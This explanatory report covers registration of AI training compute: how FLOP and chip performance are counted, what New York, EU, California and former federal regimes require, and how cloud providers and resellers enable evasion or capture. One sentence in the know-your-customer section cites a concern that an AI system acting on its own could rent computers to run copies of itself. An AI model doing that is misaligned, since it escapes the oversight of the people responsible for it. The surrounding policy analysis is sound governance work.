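# Registration of AI training compute: how intermediaries can evade it or capture it

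## What is registered, and who stands between the authority and the training run

Registration of AI training compute requires companies to report facts about a large AI model, or the hardware behind it, to a public authority. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies must register when that number, or the combined speed of a group of chips, passes a threshold. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, introduced the first such threshold, and the European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024.

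The authority rarely observes a training run directly and relies instead on a form. The chips, the computing time or the form may first have passed through several intermediary companies, such as a cloud provider, a reseller, a firm that files documents for a fee, or an auditor. Some intermediaries can help a developer avoid registration, and some can use the register for their own profit. How easily they can do either depends on what the developer has to file and who else holds a record of it.

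### Counting operations and counting chips

Engineers count training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Legal thresholds stand at totals such as 10^25 or 10^26. For language models a standard approximation gives the total before training begins:

C = 6ND

Training compute can be estimated as C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds another 4. For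 a planned model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must register this model where the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, but not where it is 10^26.

The formula covers only the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that no standard has been agreed for what belongs in the total. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase on a broad body of data. The EU's cumulative count also includes later fine-tuning and the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Two honest developers could therefore report different figures for the same model if the law left the definition open.

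FLOP measure an amount of work, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. US export controls have their own unit for speed, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on a chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles this rate because the industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so including the length stops a seller from making a chip look slower or faster by choosing the format. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600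 trillion on 8-bit numbers. According to the copy of the US rules on CustomsMobile, applicants for an export licence add up the TPP of every chip in each item on the application.

The length of a training run links the two units. Take a hypothetical chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 16,000, and assume that it sustains 40% of its peak. A group of 20,000 such chips would finish the run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP in about 87 days, and half as many would need 174 days. Under US rules in February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* let exporters ship up to 26.9 million TPP a year directly to one final recipient. That is about 1,680 of the hypothetical chips, which would need nearly three years for the same run. A register of chips therefore shows what their owners could train in a given time,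 but an authority needs a record of use to learn what they did train.

### Why compute, of all things

A developer combines compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and a regulator could in principle ask for a register of any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for preferring compute. Large training runs are detectable, because they occupy thousands of chips in buildings with conspicuous power and cooling; the paper cites an estimate of only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts in 2023. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. Compute is also quantifiable, and only a few firms supply it. In the paper's figures, mostly from 2020 to 2023, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre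 graphics processors, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 90% of advanced chips produced under contract, and the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon.

A threshold in FLOP is also practical, because developers can work out how much compute a run will use before they start, and it spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford runs of that size. But it is a poor measure of danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats it as a filter that should trigger closer scrutiny, partly because algorithms improve. The article cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. If that pace held, a developer could match today's 10^26-FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about two and a half years, and a threshold that nobody updated would miss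 it.

*Beyond Training* (2026) reports Alexander's broader objection that capable open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have made control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete. This objection applies more to using models than to training them. Someone still had to train the downloadable model, and the authority can register that training run if it took place within its reach.

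The harder problem is that most of the four properties belong to hardware. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but a training run is an event that leaves behind a file of parameters and some logs. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that finding a data centre does not reveal which models its customers train there. The authority therefore depends on what somebody chose to record about those models.

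### Registration, third-party reports and licences

Discussions of compute tend to conflate registration, licensing and third-party reporting. Registration is a duty to file facts with an authority, whose approval is not required. For example, a developer tells the authority that it is training a model of 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and goes ahead. A licence is permission that the developer must get from the authority before starting, and the authority may refuse it. A third-party report is a record of the same fact from somebody other than the registrant. Tax offices have long used such reports to compare the wages an employer says it paid with the employee's return. A cloud provider that reports a customer's large training run plays the same role as the employer.

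*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that regulators could run a reporting system above a compute threshold now. It judges that licences enforced by the hardware, through cryptographic permits that expire unless renewed, still need research. For now, therefore, both registers and licences depend on paperwork, which people can get wrong or falsify.

### From the chip designer to the developer

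The 20,000 chips in the example start with a designer such as Nvidia, which pays a contract manufacturer to make them. The designer knows how many chips of each type it has sold and who first bought them. A server maker mounts the chips in machines, and knows which chips went into which machine and who ordered it. A distributor may then buy the servers and resell them, in which case it knows who paid and where they were delivered. Server makers and distributors probably know little about what happens to a machine after delivery, unless someone makes a warranty claim on it.

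The data centre operator provides the building, electricity and cooling. It can read the power meter, so it can roughly estimate how much hardware is running, but the machines may belong to a tenant, and the operator may not know what the tenant computes. The cloud provider owns or leases the machines and rents out time on them. It has billing details for each customer and basic technical data on how the hardware is used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these data are probably enough to estimate how much compute a job uses. A reseller buys time on the machines in bulk and sells it to its own customers. The cloud provider's records list the reseller as the customer and may not name the firm that buys from it. The developer is at the end of the chain and is the only party who knows N, D and the purpose of the model.

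Every sale or sublease replaces the old name with a new one, so after a long chain of them the register no longer shows who is training. When the chain is very short, with one company owning the data centre, running the cloud and training the model, nobody outside that company holds a separate record of the run. Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at, or in partnership with, the largest cloud companies. Their proposals therefore cover providers who supply computing to themselves, so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal.

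An authority can try to oversee parties further along the chain by imposing duties on one of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants who want case-by-case review of certain chip exports to China to name the remote users in listed countries who will have access to the chips, and to certify that the recipient screens its own customers. The authority then has more information on paper, but most of what it knows about the users at the end of the chain comes from the applicant and the recipient.

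Other intermediaries never touch a chip. They handle statements about chips and training runs:

- A filing agent prepares and submits forms for a client. It usually knows what the client has told it, and may have no means of knowing more.
- An auditor examines a client's records and vouches for them to outsiders. Testing laboratories and certifiers do similar work on products and procedures.
- A registry operator keeps the register itself. It may be a government office or a private body under contract, and it commonly has a say over the form of entries, the fees and who may search them.

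*Regulatory Markets* (2023) found that existing approaches to AI governance already relied heavily on private standard-setters, auditors and certifiers. The 2026 chip rule shows how much an authority may feel it must specify before trusting such a body. The laboratory that checks each shipment must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there, and hold no financial interest in any party to the deal. Ownership could sway a laboratory, but so could the hope of future orders, which is harder to prohibit by law.

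### Regulator, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) offers a model from political science that fits all of these arrangements. It adds an intermediary (I) to the usual picture of regulation, in which a regulator (R) makes rules and a target (T) follows them. The intermediary may supply expertise, help the target comply, monitor the target's behaviour or persuade outsiders that the target deserves trust. In a compute register, R is the authority, T is the developer, and I is the cloud provider, the auditor or the filing agent. A cloud provider that trains its own models is both I and T, so it reports on itself.

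Either the authority or the developer may bring in the intermediary. *Intermediaries in Regulatory Governance* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2015) allows for intermediaries who work for either the rule-maker or the rule-taker. Their *Enriching the RIT framework* stresses that intermediaries pursue their own goals, so it matters who selects them and how. An auditor that a developer picks and pays may favor that developer.

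*Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck 2017) adds change over time to the model, using credit rating agencies as its case. Financial regulators wrote private credit ratings into their rules for decades, blamed the agencies after the financial crisis, and then found that they could not easily do without them. Kruck argues that an intermediary is harder to remove the more power of its own it had at the start, the more authority the regulator gave it, and the longer the arrangement lasts. Regulators stop developing the skills that the intermediary supplies, and soon have nobody else to turn to. The largest cloud companies would start with a lot of power of their own, since they own the machines and the logs.

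### Evasion, avoidance and capture

Evasion means breaking a registration duty by hiding facts, while avoidance means lawfully arranging one's affairs so that the duty does not apply. A developer who stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10^25 has avoided registration, while one who trains to 6 × 10^25 and reports 9 × 10^24 has evaded it. The distinction depends on the wording of the law. Renting computers through a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name is lawful if the form requires only the customer's name. It becomes evasion if the form requires the name of the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls the company) and the answer is false.

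Capture means bending a rule, an authority or an intermediary to serve private interests instead of the rule's purpose. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) summarizes earlier work on the three-party model as covering targets who capture intermediaries and intermediaries who capture regulators, and itself examines regulators who do the capturing. In a compute register, capture of an intermediary differs from capture of the rule. An auditor who overlooks a paying client's false total is a captured intermediary. The entry is wrong but the rule is still sound, so replacing the auditor solves the problem. The rule itself is captured if a large cloud company persuades the authority to accept reports only in a format that the company's own software produces. Every entry may then be accurate, but the rule serves the company, and replacing an auditor would not change that.

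### When evasion pays

A simple inequality covers the incentive to evade. Let B be the burden that the developer escapes, P the price that the intermediary charges for its help, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. Evasion pays when

B > P + qF

Suppose, with invented figures, that registering properly would cost a developer $5 million in staff time, delay and disclosure, that a front company (one that buys or rents in its own name for someone else) charges $1 million, and that the penalty for evasion is $20 million. Evasion saves the developer $4 million, so on average it is profitable if the chance of detection is below 20%. An authority can deter it by raising the penalty or the chance of detection or, as people tend to forget, by making registration less burdensome.

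The authority can also raise P by fining resellers or filing agents, because an intermediary who risks a penalty will charge more for its help. Whether the authority fines the intermediary or its client matters mainly because some of them can't pay. A front company with no assets has almost nothing to lose from a fine, so it can still sell its name cheaply.

The term qF drops out for avoidance, since there is nothing unlawful to detect. Avoidance pays whenever B exceeds the cost of the rearrangement. Heavier penalties do not change this, so preventing avoidance requires a better definition of the duty.

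The size of B also affects how far evidence from chip smuggling applies to registers. Export controls are a licensing system, and for a buyer whom the authority would refuse, B is the value of the whole project. Such a buyer will pay intermediaries well and take large risks. A developer who only has to file a form has much less to gain from hiding, unless registration leads to costly tests and inspections or exposes a party whom the law bars from having the chips.

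## What the registration and licensing regimes require

A developer's gain from staying off a register depends on what it would have to file, which duties follow from filing, and the penalty if the authority finds out. The regimes differ greatly on all three. New York requires companies to disclose their owners and contacts, the European Union requires them to submit their estimate of training compute, and California keeps no register. The planned model from the previous section, which would use 6 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 chips, is a useful test case because it lies above some of the thresholds and below others.

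### New York's disclosure statement

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The law firm Davis Polk reported that Governor Kathy Hochul approved a first version in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version in March 2026. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026, and large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until January 1 to register. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new unit of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the law.

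A "large frontier developer" must register. Under the amending bill, in the text published by the New York State Assembly, a company qualifies if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and it has either trained a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations or started a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The company must also develop, deploy or operate the model at least partly in New York. Accredited New York universities are exempt for their academic research.

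The test model, at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, falls below the compute threshold. Doubling its parameters to a trillion would bring the run to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the developer would have to register only if it also had enough revenue. A start-up that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing could train the largest model in the world without registering. It would still have to publish a short transparency report when it deployed the model and tell the state about any critical safety incident. The National Law Review lists both duties as applying to frontier developers generally.

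The contents of the filing are in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives in full. The developer must state:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, this means everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more, and everyone who did so in the preceding five years. If it is publicly traded, only owners of 50% or more count, so a listed company without a majority shareholder has nobody to name;
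- three contacts who will answer official inquiries.

A company has to register because it passed 10^26 FLOP, but the statutory list does not require it to state how many FLOP it used, for how many models, or in whose data centre. Neither the transparency report nor the act's general ban on false statements fills this gap. The report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the ban as covering catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. DIGIT could require compute figures without new legislation, because section 1428 also requires developers to supply any other information the office demands.

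New York's scheme is a registration duty with a fee attached. As under a licensing law, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But the section gives the office no power to turn down a developer who has filed a complete statement and paid the fee, which is a pro rata share of what the state spends on administering the act.

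Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the reported information changes materially. A new training run does not by itself require renewal. A developer who registers in December 2026 and then trains three larger models may have nothing to add until the end of 2028, as long as its owners, addresses and contacts stay the same. The office publishes a list of the developers who have filed, without their contact details. The list is probably the most useful part of the scheme for catching evaders, because a rival, a journalist or a former employee can notice a missing name.

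The act expressly requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit, but not their disclosure statements. The office would also have few staff to review them. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a thin news report, puts the state's budget for the act at $10.4 million, which covers computer systems as well as staff, and names the office's first employee. The National Law Review advises developers to prepare a "coverage memorandum" with their computing assumptions and their affiliates' revenue. The memorandum would contain the information an inspector needs, but it stays in the developer's files unless somebody asks for it.

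A company that operates without a current statement, or that leaves false information in one uncorrected, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. It must also pay any share of the costs that it owes. The penalty comes to $365,000 over a year, whatever the company's size. That is 0.073% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and about 0.0018% for one that takes in $20 billion.

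The penalty wording is ambiguous in two places. For a false statement, the daily penalty runs while the company "fails to correct" it, but the section does not specify whether the days count from the filing or from when the office points out the error. The penalty clause also applies to whoever develops or operates a "large frontier model", which the act never defines. A court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but a defaulter could spend some time disputing that.

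The Attorney General, who announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, can seek larger penalties in court, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, does not report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. A missing disclosure statement might count as a document that the developer failed to transmit, though the National Law Review treats the two sets of penalties as distinct. According to The Paypers, a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would proceed against companies that do not register. The superseded version of the act set the Attorney General's maximum penalties at $10 million and $30 million, according to JD Supra.

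By the inequality from the previous section, the daily penalty is a weak deterrent on its own. Suppose ten developers split the $10.4 million equally in one year, so each owes $1.04 million. A developer who hides for that year and is then caught by the office pays its share plus $365,000 in daily penalties, for a total of $1.405 million. If it needs no intermediary, so that P = 0, hiding saves money on average whenever the chance of detection is below 74%. If the Attorney General also won the full $1 million for a first violation, the break-even chance would fall to about 43%. The number of developers is invented, and the calculation leaves out embarrassment, which would matter to a company with a brand to protect.

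If OpenAI or Anthropic failed to register, they would almost certainly be caught, since everyone expects to see them on the list. The penalty matters for companies whose training runs are less visible. A bank, trading firm or industrial group with more than $500 million in revenue would be well known, but it could pass 10^26 FLOP on a model that it uses only internally, and nobody outside would notice that it was missing from the list.

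### Notification to the European Commission

The duty in the EU's AI Act depends on the model and has no revenue test. Article 51 treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The law presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The test model used six times that amount, so the presumption applies to it.

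Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met" (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*). In practice, the provider knows that the model will meet the condition before it does. On its 20,000 chips the test model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14 and a half days of training, but its developer would have reserved those chips long before. The Act's preamble relies on this, noting that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*). A provider who waits until the model crosses the threshold has therefore probably missed the deadline.

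The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes the amount of compute and how the provider estimated it. An official with both can at least redo the calculation and see whether the provider left out a phase of training. An annex to the European Commission's guidelines (2025) covers training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it.

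A provider must first notify, but may use the notification to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute. This lawful way to contest the classification gives it less reason to hide. A provider whose model keeps the classification has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. B in the inequality includes the cost of this work, and a provider that would rather avoid it has a motive to keep its compute estimate just below 10^25.

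If the Commission becomes aware of a model that nobody notified, it may designate the model on its own initiative. Articles 91 and 92 of the Act let it demand documents and carry out its own evaluations. It has been able to enforce these duties, including with fines, since August 2, 2026, and providers of models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. But Article 52 does not require cloud providers to tell the Commission about a customer's run, so the Commission would have to learn of an unreported model from a leak, the press, or the model's performance once it was on sale.

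Article 101 allows heavier fines than New York's, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $500 million, 3% is $15 million, about forty times what a year of New York's daily penalty would cost. The maximum rises with revenue, reaching $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion, though an actual fine may be much lower.

### California, which has no register

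California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers large developers at the same thresholds as New York's law, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The law firm Morrison Foerster found in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. A similar law in Illinois will also require independent audits from the start of 2027.

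But California does not require developers to register. The state learns that a company considers itself covered when the company publishes a safety framework or sends in a report. A covered company that doesn't publish a framework breaks the law, and the possible penalty is larger than a year of New York's daily penalties. But California has no official list that would show the company is missing, so someone has to suspect that it should have published. The state also receives no list of companies' owners.

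New York's extra paperwork therefore gives the state a list of companies, some information about who is behind them, and a contact at each, but no information about the training runs. In both states, the company itself determines whether it has passed 10^26 FLOP, so a company that undercounts, by mistake or on purpose, does not appear in the filings.

### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The US government had earlier tried requiring reports on both training runs and hardware. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Department of Commerce to impose the requirement. Companies developing a sufficiently large model, or intending to, had to report on its training, on who held the finished parameters and how they protected them, and on the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and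 total computing power.

Until the department set its own definitions, the thresholds were 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second within one data centre, which equals 100,000 of the hypothetical chips from the previous section. The test model's 20,000 chips would therefore have gone unreported, and so would the model itself.

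A cluster that just met the reporting threshold, running at 40% of its peak, would complete a training run at the model threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. An official who saw a report of such a cluster but no report of a large model therefore had a reason to ask what the cluster was being used for. If the developer rented the cluster, the owner's filing could also serve as a third-party report on the developer. A company that trained the model on its own cluster filed both reports itself, so officials had no outside report to compare against.

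When the report *Certified Safe* (2024) appeared, no existing model had passed the order's threshold. The order also had a narrow legal basis. It relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government survey industry for defence purposes and punishes wilful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a company, but the prison term is more serious for the manager who signs the form.

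In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation that would have replaced the order's temporary arrangements with a standing duty to report every quarter. It had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction the proposal was based on. The federal duty ended after about fifteen months because of an election, so developers and cloud companies that disliked it did not need to evade it or bend it to their interests.

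Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later proposed a stricter regime in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and parameters on request. Violators would face steep daily fines. The department could propose a new threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. This requirement protects the threshold from quiet lobbying inside the department but makes it slow to update as algorithms improve.

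### Approval before training

*Certified Safe* goes further and sets out a full licensing system, modelled on the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. A developer that plans to train above a large compute threshold would first apply for a Training Authorization. In the application, the developer would specify the model, give a training timetable, estimate how the model's capabilities will progress, and verify that agreed safety and security measures are in place. Training could not start until the regulator approved the application.

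The regulator would then monitor the training run. During the run, it would list the requirements for lawful deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. After training, the developer would carry out the experiments and the regulator would check the results. A model that satisfied every requirement would receive a deployment card stating the conditions under which the developer may offer it and the safety measures that must continue afterwards.

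The case for this rests largely on the record of similar systems. The report partly credits aircraft certification for the safety of American commercial aviation, which has had two deaths since 2010 on more than ten million flights a year. It also cites the history of US drug approval. After a liquid medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after another drug disaster, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials. Under such a deadline, the product goes ahead unless the authority objects in time, which makes the system a hybrid of registration and licensing. Applied to training runs, a deadline would protect developers from regulatory delay, but it would expose the public to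 runs that an overworked regulator had not managed to review in time.

*Certified Safe* itself lists several good reasons for doubt. Nobody yet has a complete set of requirements that would show a model is safe, or experiments that reliably test whether a model meets them, whereas aircraft engineers have had decades to develop theirs. A developer might also use a model internally without permission, and no customer would notice.

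As with export licences, a developer who could be refused, or delayed for months in a race with competitors, has more to gain from hiding than one who only has to file a form. The regulator would know a great deal about the runs it monitored, but it would start monitoring only after a developer declared that a run would exceed the threshold. *Certified Safe* in effect acknowledges this gap by listing research on tracking and detecting compute use among its urgent recommendations.

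### Registration of clusters

Scher and colleagues (2025) would instead register the machines, starting with every cluster above 16 H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip about as fast as the hypothetical chip in the previous section, and an "equivalent" is any amount of other hardware with the same computing power. The federal order's threshold for clusters was roughly 100,000 such chips, about 6,000 times higher.

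Sixteen chips working at 40% of their peak perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year, so they would need 50 years to reach the EU's threshold and 500 to reach New York's. A 16-chip registration threshold therefore makes sense if the aim is to locate nearly all the world's capable chips, including those an owner might later combine or deliberately keep apart, rather than to regulate what one cluster can train by itself.

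A hardware register is much easier to verify than a register of training runs. An inspector can expose a false entry about hardware for as long as the chips stay in the building, but a developer can delete the logs of a run.

However, it no longer exempts small organisations. Sixteen chips fill about two ordinary AI servers, which a university department or a medium-sized firm may well own. The authority would face a great many registrants, most of them harmless, and would have to inspect a fair sample before it could rely on the entries. The register would list the 20,000 chips from the test case but not the model.

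### Who supplies the compute figure

Every training-run threshold in these regimes, whether in force, lapsed or proposed, initially depends on the developer's own calculations. The regimes differ in whether the developer has to disclose them. The EU requires disclosure, so the Commission can check the developer's figure against other evidence and punish a false statement. In New York, a developer that wrongly concludes it is below the threshold files nothing, and one that concludes it is above files a form without the figure, at least until DIGIT asks for it.

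The January 2026 export rule requires exporters to name certain remote users of their chips. It is a different kind of regime because the exporter files the report, rather than the developer who trains the model. Cluster registration also requires no statement from the developer, but only because it does not collect information about training.

| Regime | Who files, and when | What the authority receives | Penalty | Source of the compute figure |
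|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue, by January 1, 2027, then at least every two years | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | $1,000 a day; separately, up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer's own, and not among the listed contents of the filing |
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 (enforceable since August 2026) | Provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will | Compute estimate and method, with any counter-arguments | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Provider's own, with the method shown |
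| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | No registration; developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million revenue publish frameworks and report incidents | Incident reports and risk summaries | Up to $1 million per violation | Developer's own, never filed |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023 to January 2025) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; owners of clusters above 10^20 operations per second | Training plans, test results; location and power of clusters | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison, under the Defense Production Act | Developer's own for the run, cluster owner's for the hardware |
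| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, before release | The model for testing; code, data and parameters on request | Daily fines | Developer's own at the start; testers could then examine the materials |
| *Certified Safe* (proposed) | Developers above a large threshold still to be set, before training | Full plan, then access to the run | Not fixed here; no lawful training or deployment without approval | Developer's own at the start, then the regulator's monitoring |
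| Scher and colleagues (proposed) | Holders of clusters above 16 H100 equivalents | A record of the hardware | Not fixed here | None for training; inspectors can count the chips |

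## Cloud providers and resellers as the source of information

A cloud provider's billing records are the most obvious basis for a third-party report on a training run. But if the compute was sold through a reseller, the provider may know only the reseller's name. The provider also earns money from the customers it might have to report or turn away.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make cloud providers identify their large customers and report the risky ones. The Department of Commerce has since proposed one narrower version, in January 2024, and issued another, an export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Lawyers already disagree about whether the department had the power to issue the export rule.

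### Identifying the customer

A know-your-customer (KYC) check establishes who a customer is before a company serves them. Banks developed the practice, and other industries have similar duties. Heim and colleagues give the example of airlines, which must check passengers' identities, keep records of them and refuse boarding in certain cases.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a cloud provider would verify a customer's identity before giving it access to a large amount of compute. US providers were not required to do this when they wrote. Egan and Heim say the check should confirm that the customer is a legitimate legal entity, partly so that an AI system acting on its own could not rent computers to run copies of itself.

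The provider would then track how much compute the customer used and compare the total with a threshold set by the government. Egan and Heim want the threshold to be high enough to apply only to frontier developers, and want the government to review it periodically as training becomes more efficient. The provider would keep records, look for signs of fraud and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile specified by the government. The government could also order the provider to refuse service.

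A report on high-risk customers would help the authority find dangerous ones, but it would not be enough to check a register. To see who failed to register, the authority needs the name of every customer above the threshold, including low-risk ones. Heim and colleagues come closer to this by suggesting that providers could confirm whether developers have complied with reporting duties.

Egan and Heim also see an advantage in controlling cloud access rather than chip sales, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while an exporter cannot take back a chip after delivery. For this reason, they opposed a complete ban on renting compute to Chinese customers. They expected that under a ban, American cloud companies would lose business and those customers would turn to suppliers the US could not observe.

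### From chip-hours to FLOP

Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, which is one chip rented for one hour. To turn a bill into training compute, the provider multiplies four numbers:

C = n × t × s × u

Here n is the number of chips, t is the rental time in seconds, s is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and u is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips sustain.

Take a customer who rents 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Dividing by the bit length of 16 gives a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds. At 40% utilisation,

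C = 1,000 × 2,592,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 10^24 FLOP

The customer's bill would show 720,000 chip-hours, so each H100-hour corresponds to about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. A provider can use this figure to convert legal thresholds into billing units. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about 7 million H100-hours, and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million. The provider could easily program an automatic alert at either level.

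The weakest number in the calculation is the utilisation, u, because an invoice shows how long the customer had the chips but not how much of their capacity was used. The same rental gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 1.3 × 10^24 at 50%. An H100 also runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who trained in that format could perform twice as many operations for the same bill at the same utilisation.

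A regulator could avoid arguments over utilisation by assuming 100%, which for 16-bit work can only overstate the total. But if the true rate were 40%, providers would report customers who had used only 40% of the threshold. It might be better to define the reporting duty in chip-hours for each type of chip and leave the conversion to the authority. Providers would then not have to make an estimate that customers could dispute.

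The bill also does not show whether the chips were used for training. A company that rents 1,000 chips to answer users' questions with a finished model pays the same as one that trains a new model on them. Heim and colleagues think that providers can probably learn to tell the two apart from technical data they already collect about how the hardware is used. They do not claim that the methods are ready, and they list detecting deliberately disguised work among the unsolved problems. A provider could not verify finer details, such as what data the customer trained on, without access to the customer's code and data, but a compute register needs only an amount, the type of work and a name.

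### Where a reseller breaks the chain

When compute is sold through a reseller, the cloud provider can see how much was used but not who used it. Suppose a reseller buys 10 million H100-hours in a year, equal to about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The cloud provider sees one customer above the EU's threshold. That customer may have sold the time to 50 small firms, each of which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and has nothing to register. Or it may have sold all the time to one developer, who should have notified the Commission.

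The provider might be able to tell which of these happened, because a single run across thousands of connected chips looks different in its technical data than 50 unrelated jobs do. But even a provider who recognises a large run learns only that one of the reseller's customers is training a large model. The reseller has that customer's name and payment details but may lack the technical data to tell what the customer is doing. If the customer is itself a reseller, the first reseller has only the second reseller's name, and the second reseller has the name of the company using the chips.

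An authority can require resellers to perform the same checks as cloud providers. It can easily enforce this against a reseller in its own country. A foreign reseller may have no staff or assets within the authority's reach, so the authority has to apply pressure through the provider that supplies the reseller.

The Department of Commerce proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024. As Heim and colleagues describe, Executive Order 14110 had called for US cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and to report those who trained highly capable models. The proposed rule would have extended these duties to foreign resellers of American cloud services. A US provider would have had to make sure that each of its foreign resellers ran its own programme for identifying customers, and to stop supplying any that did not.

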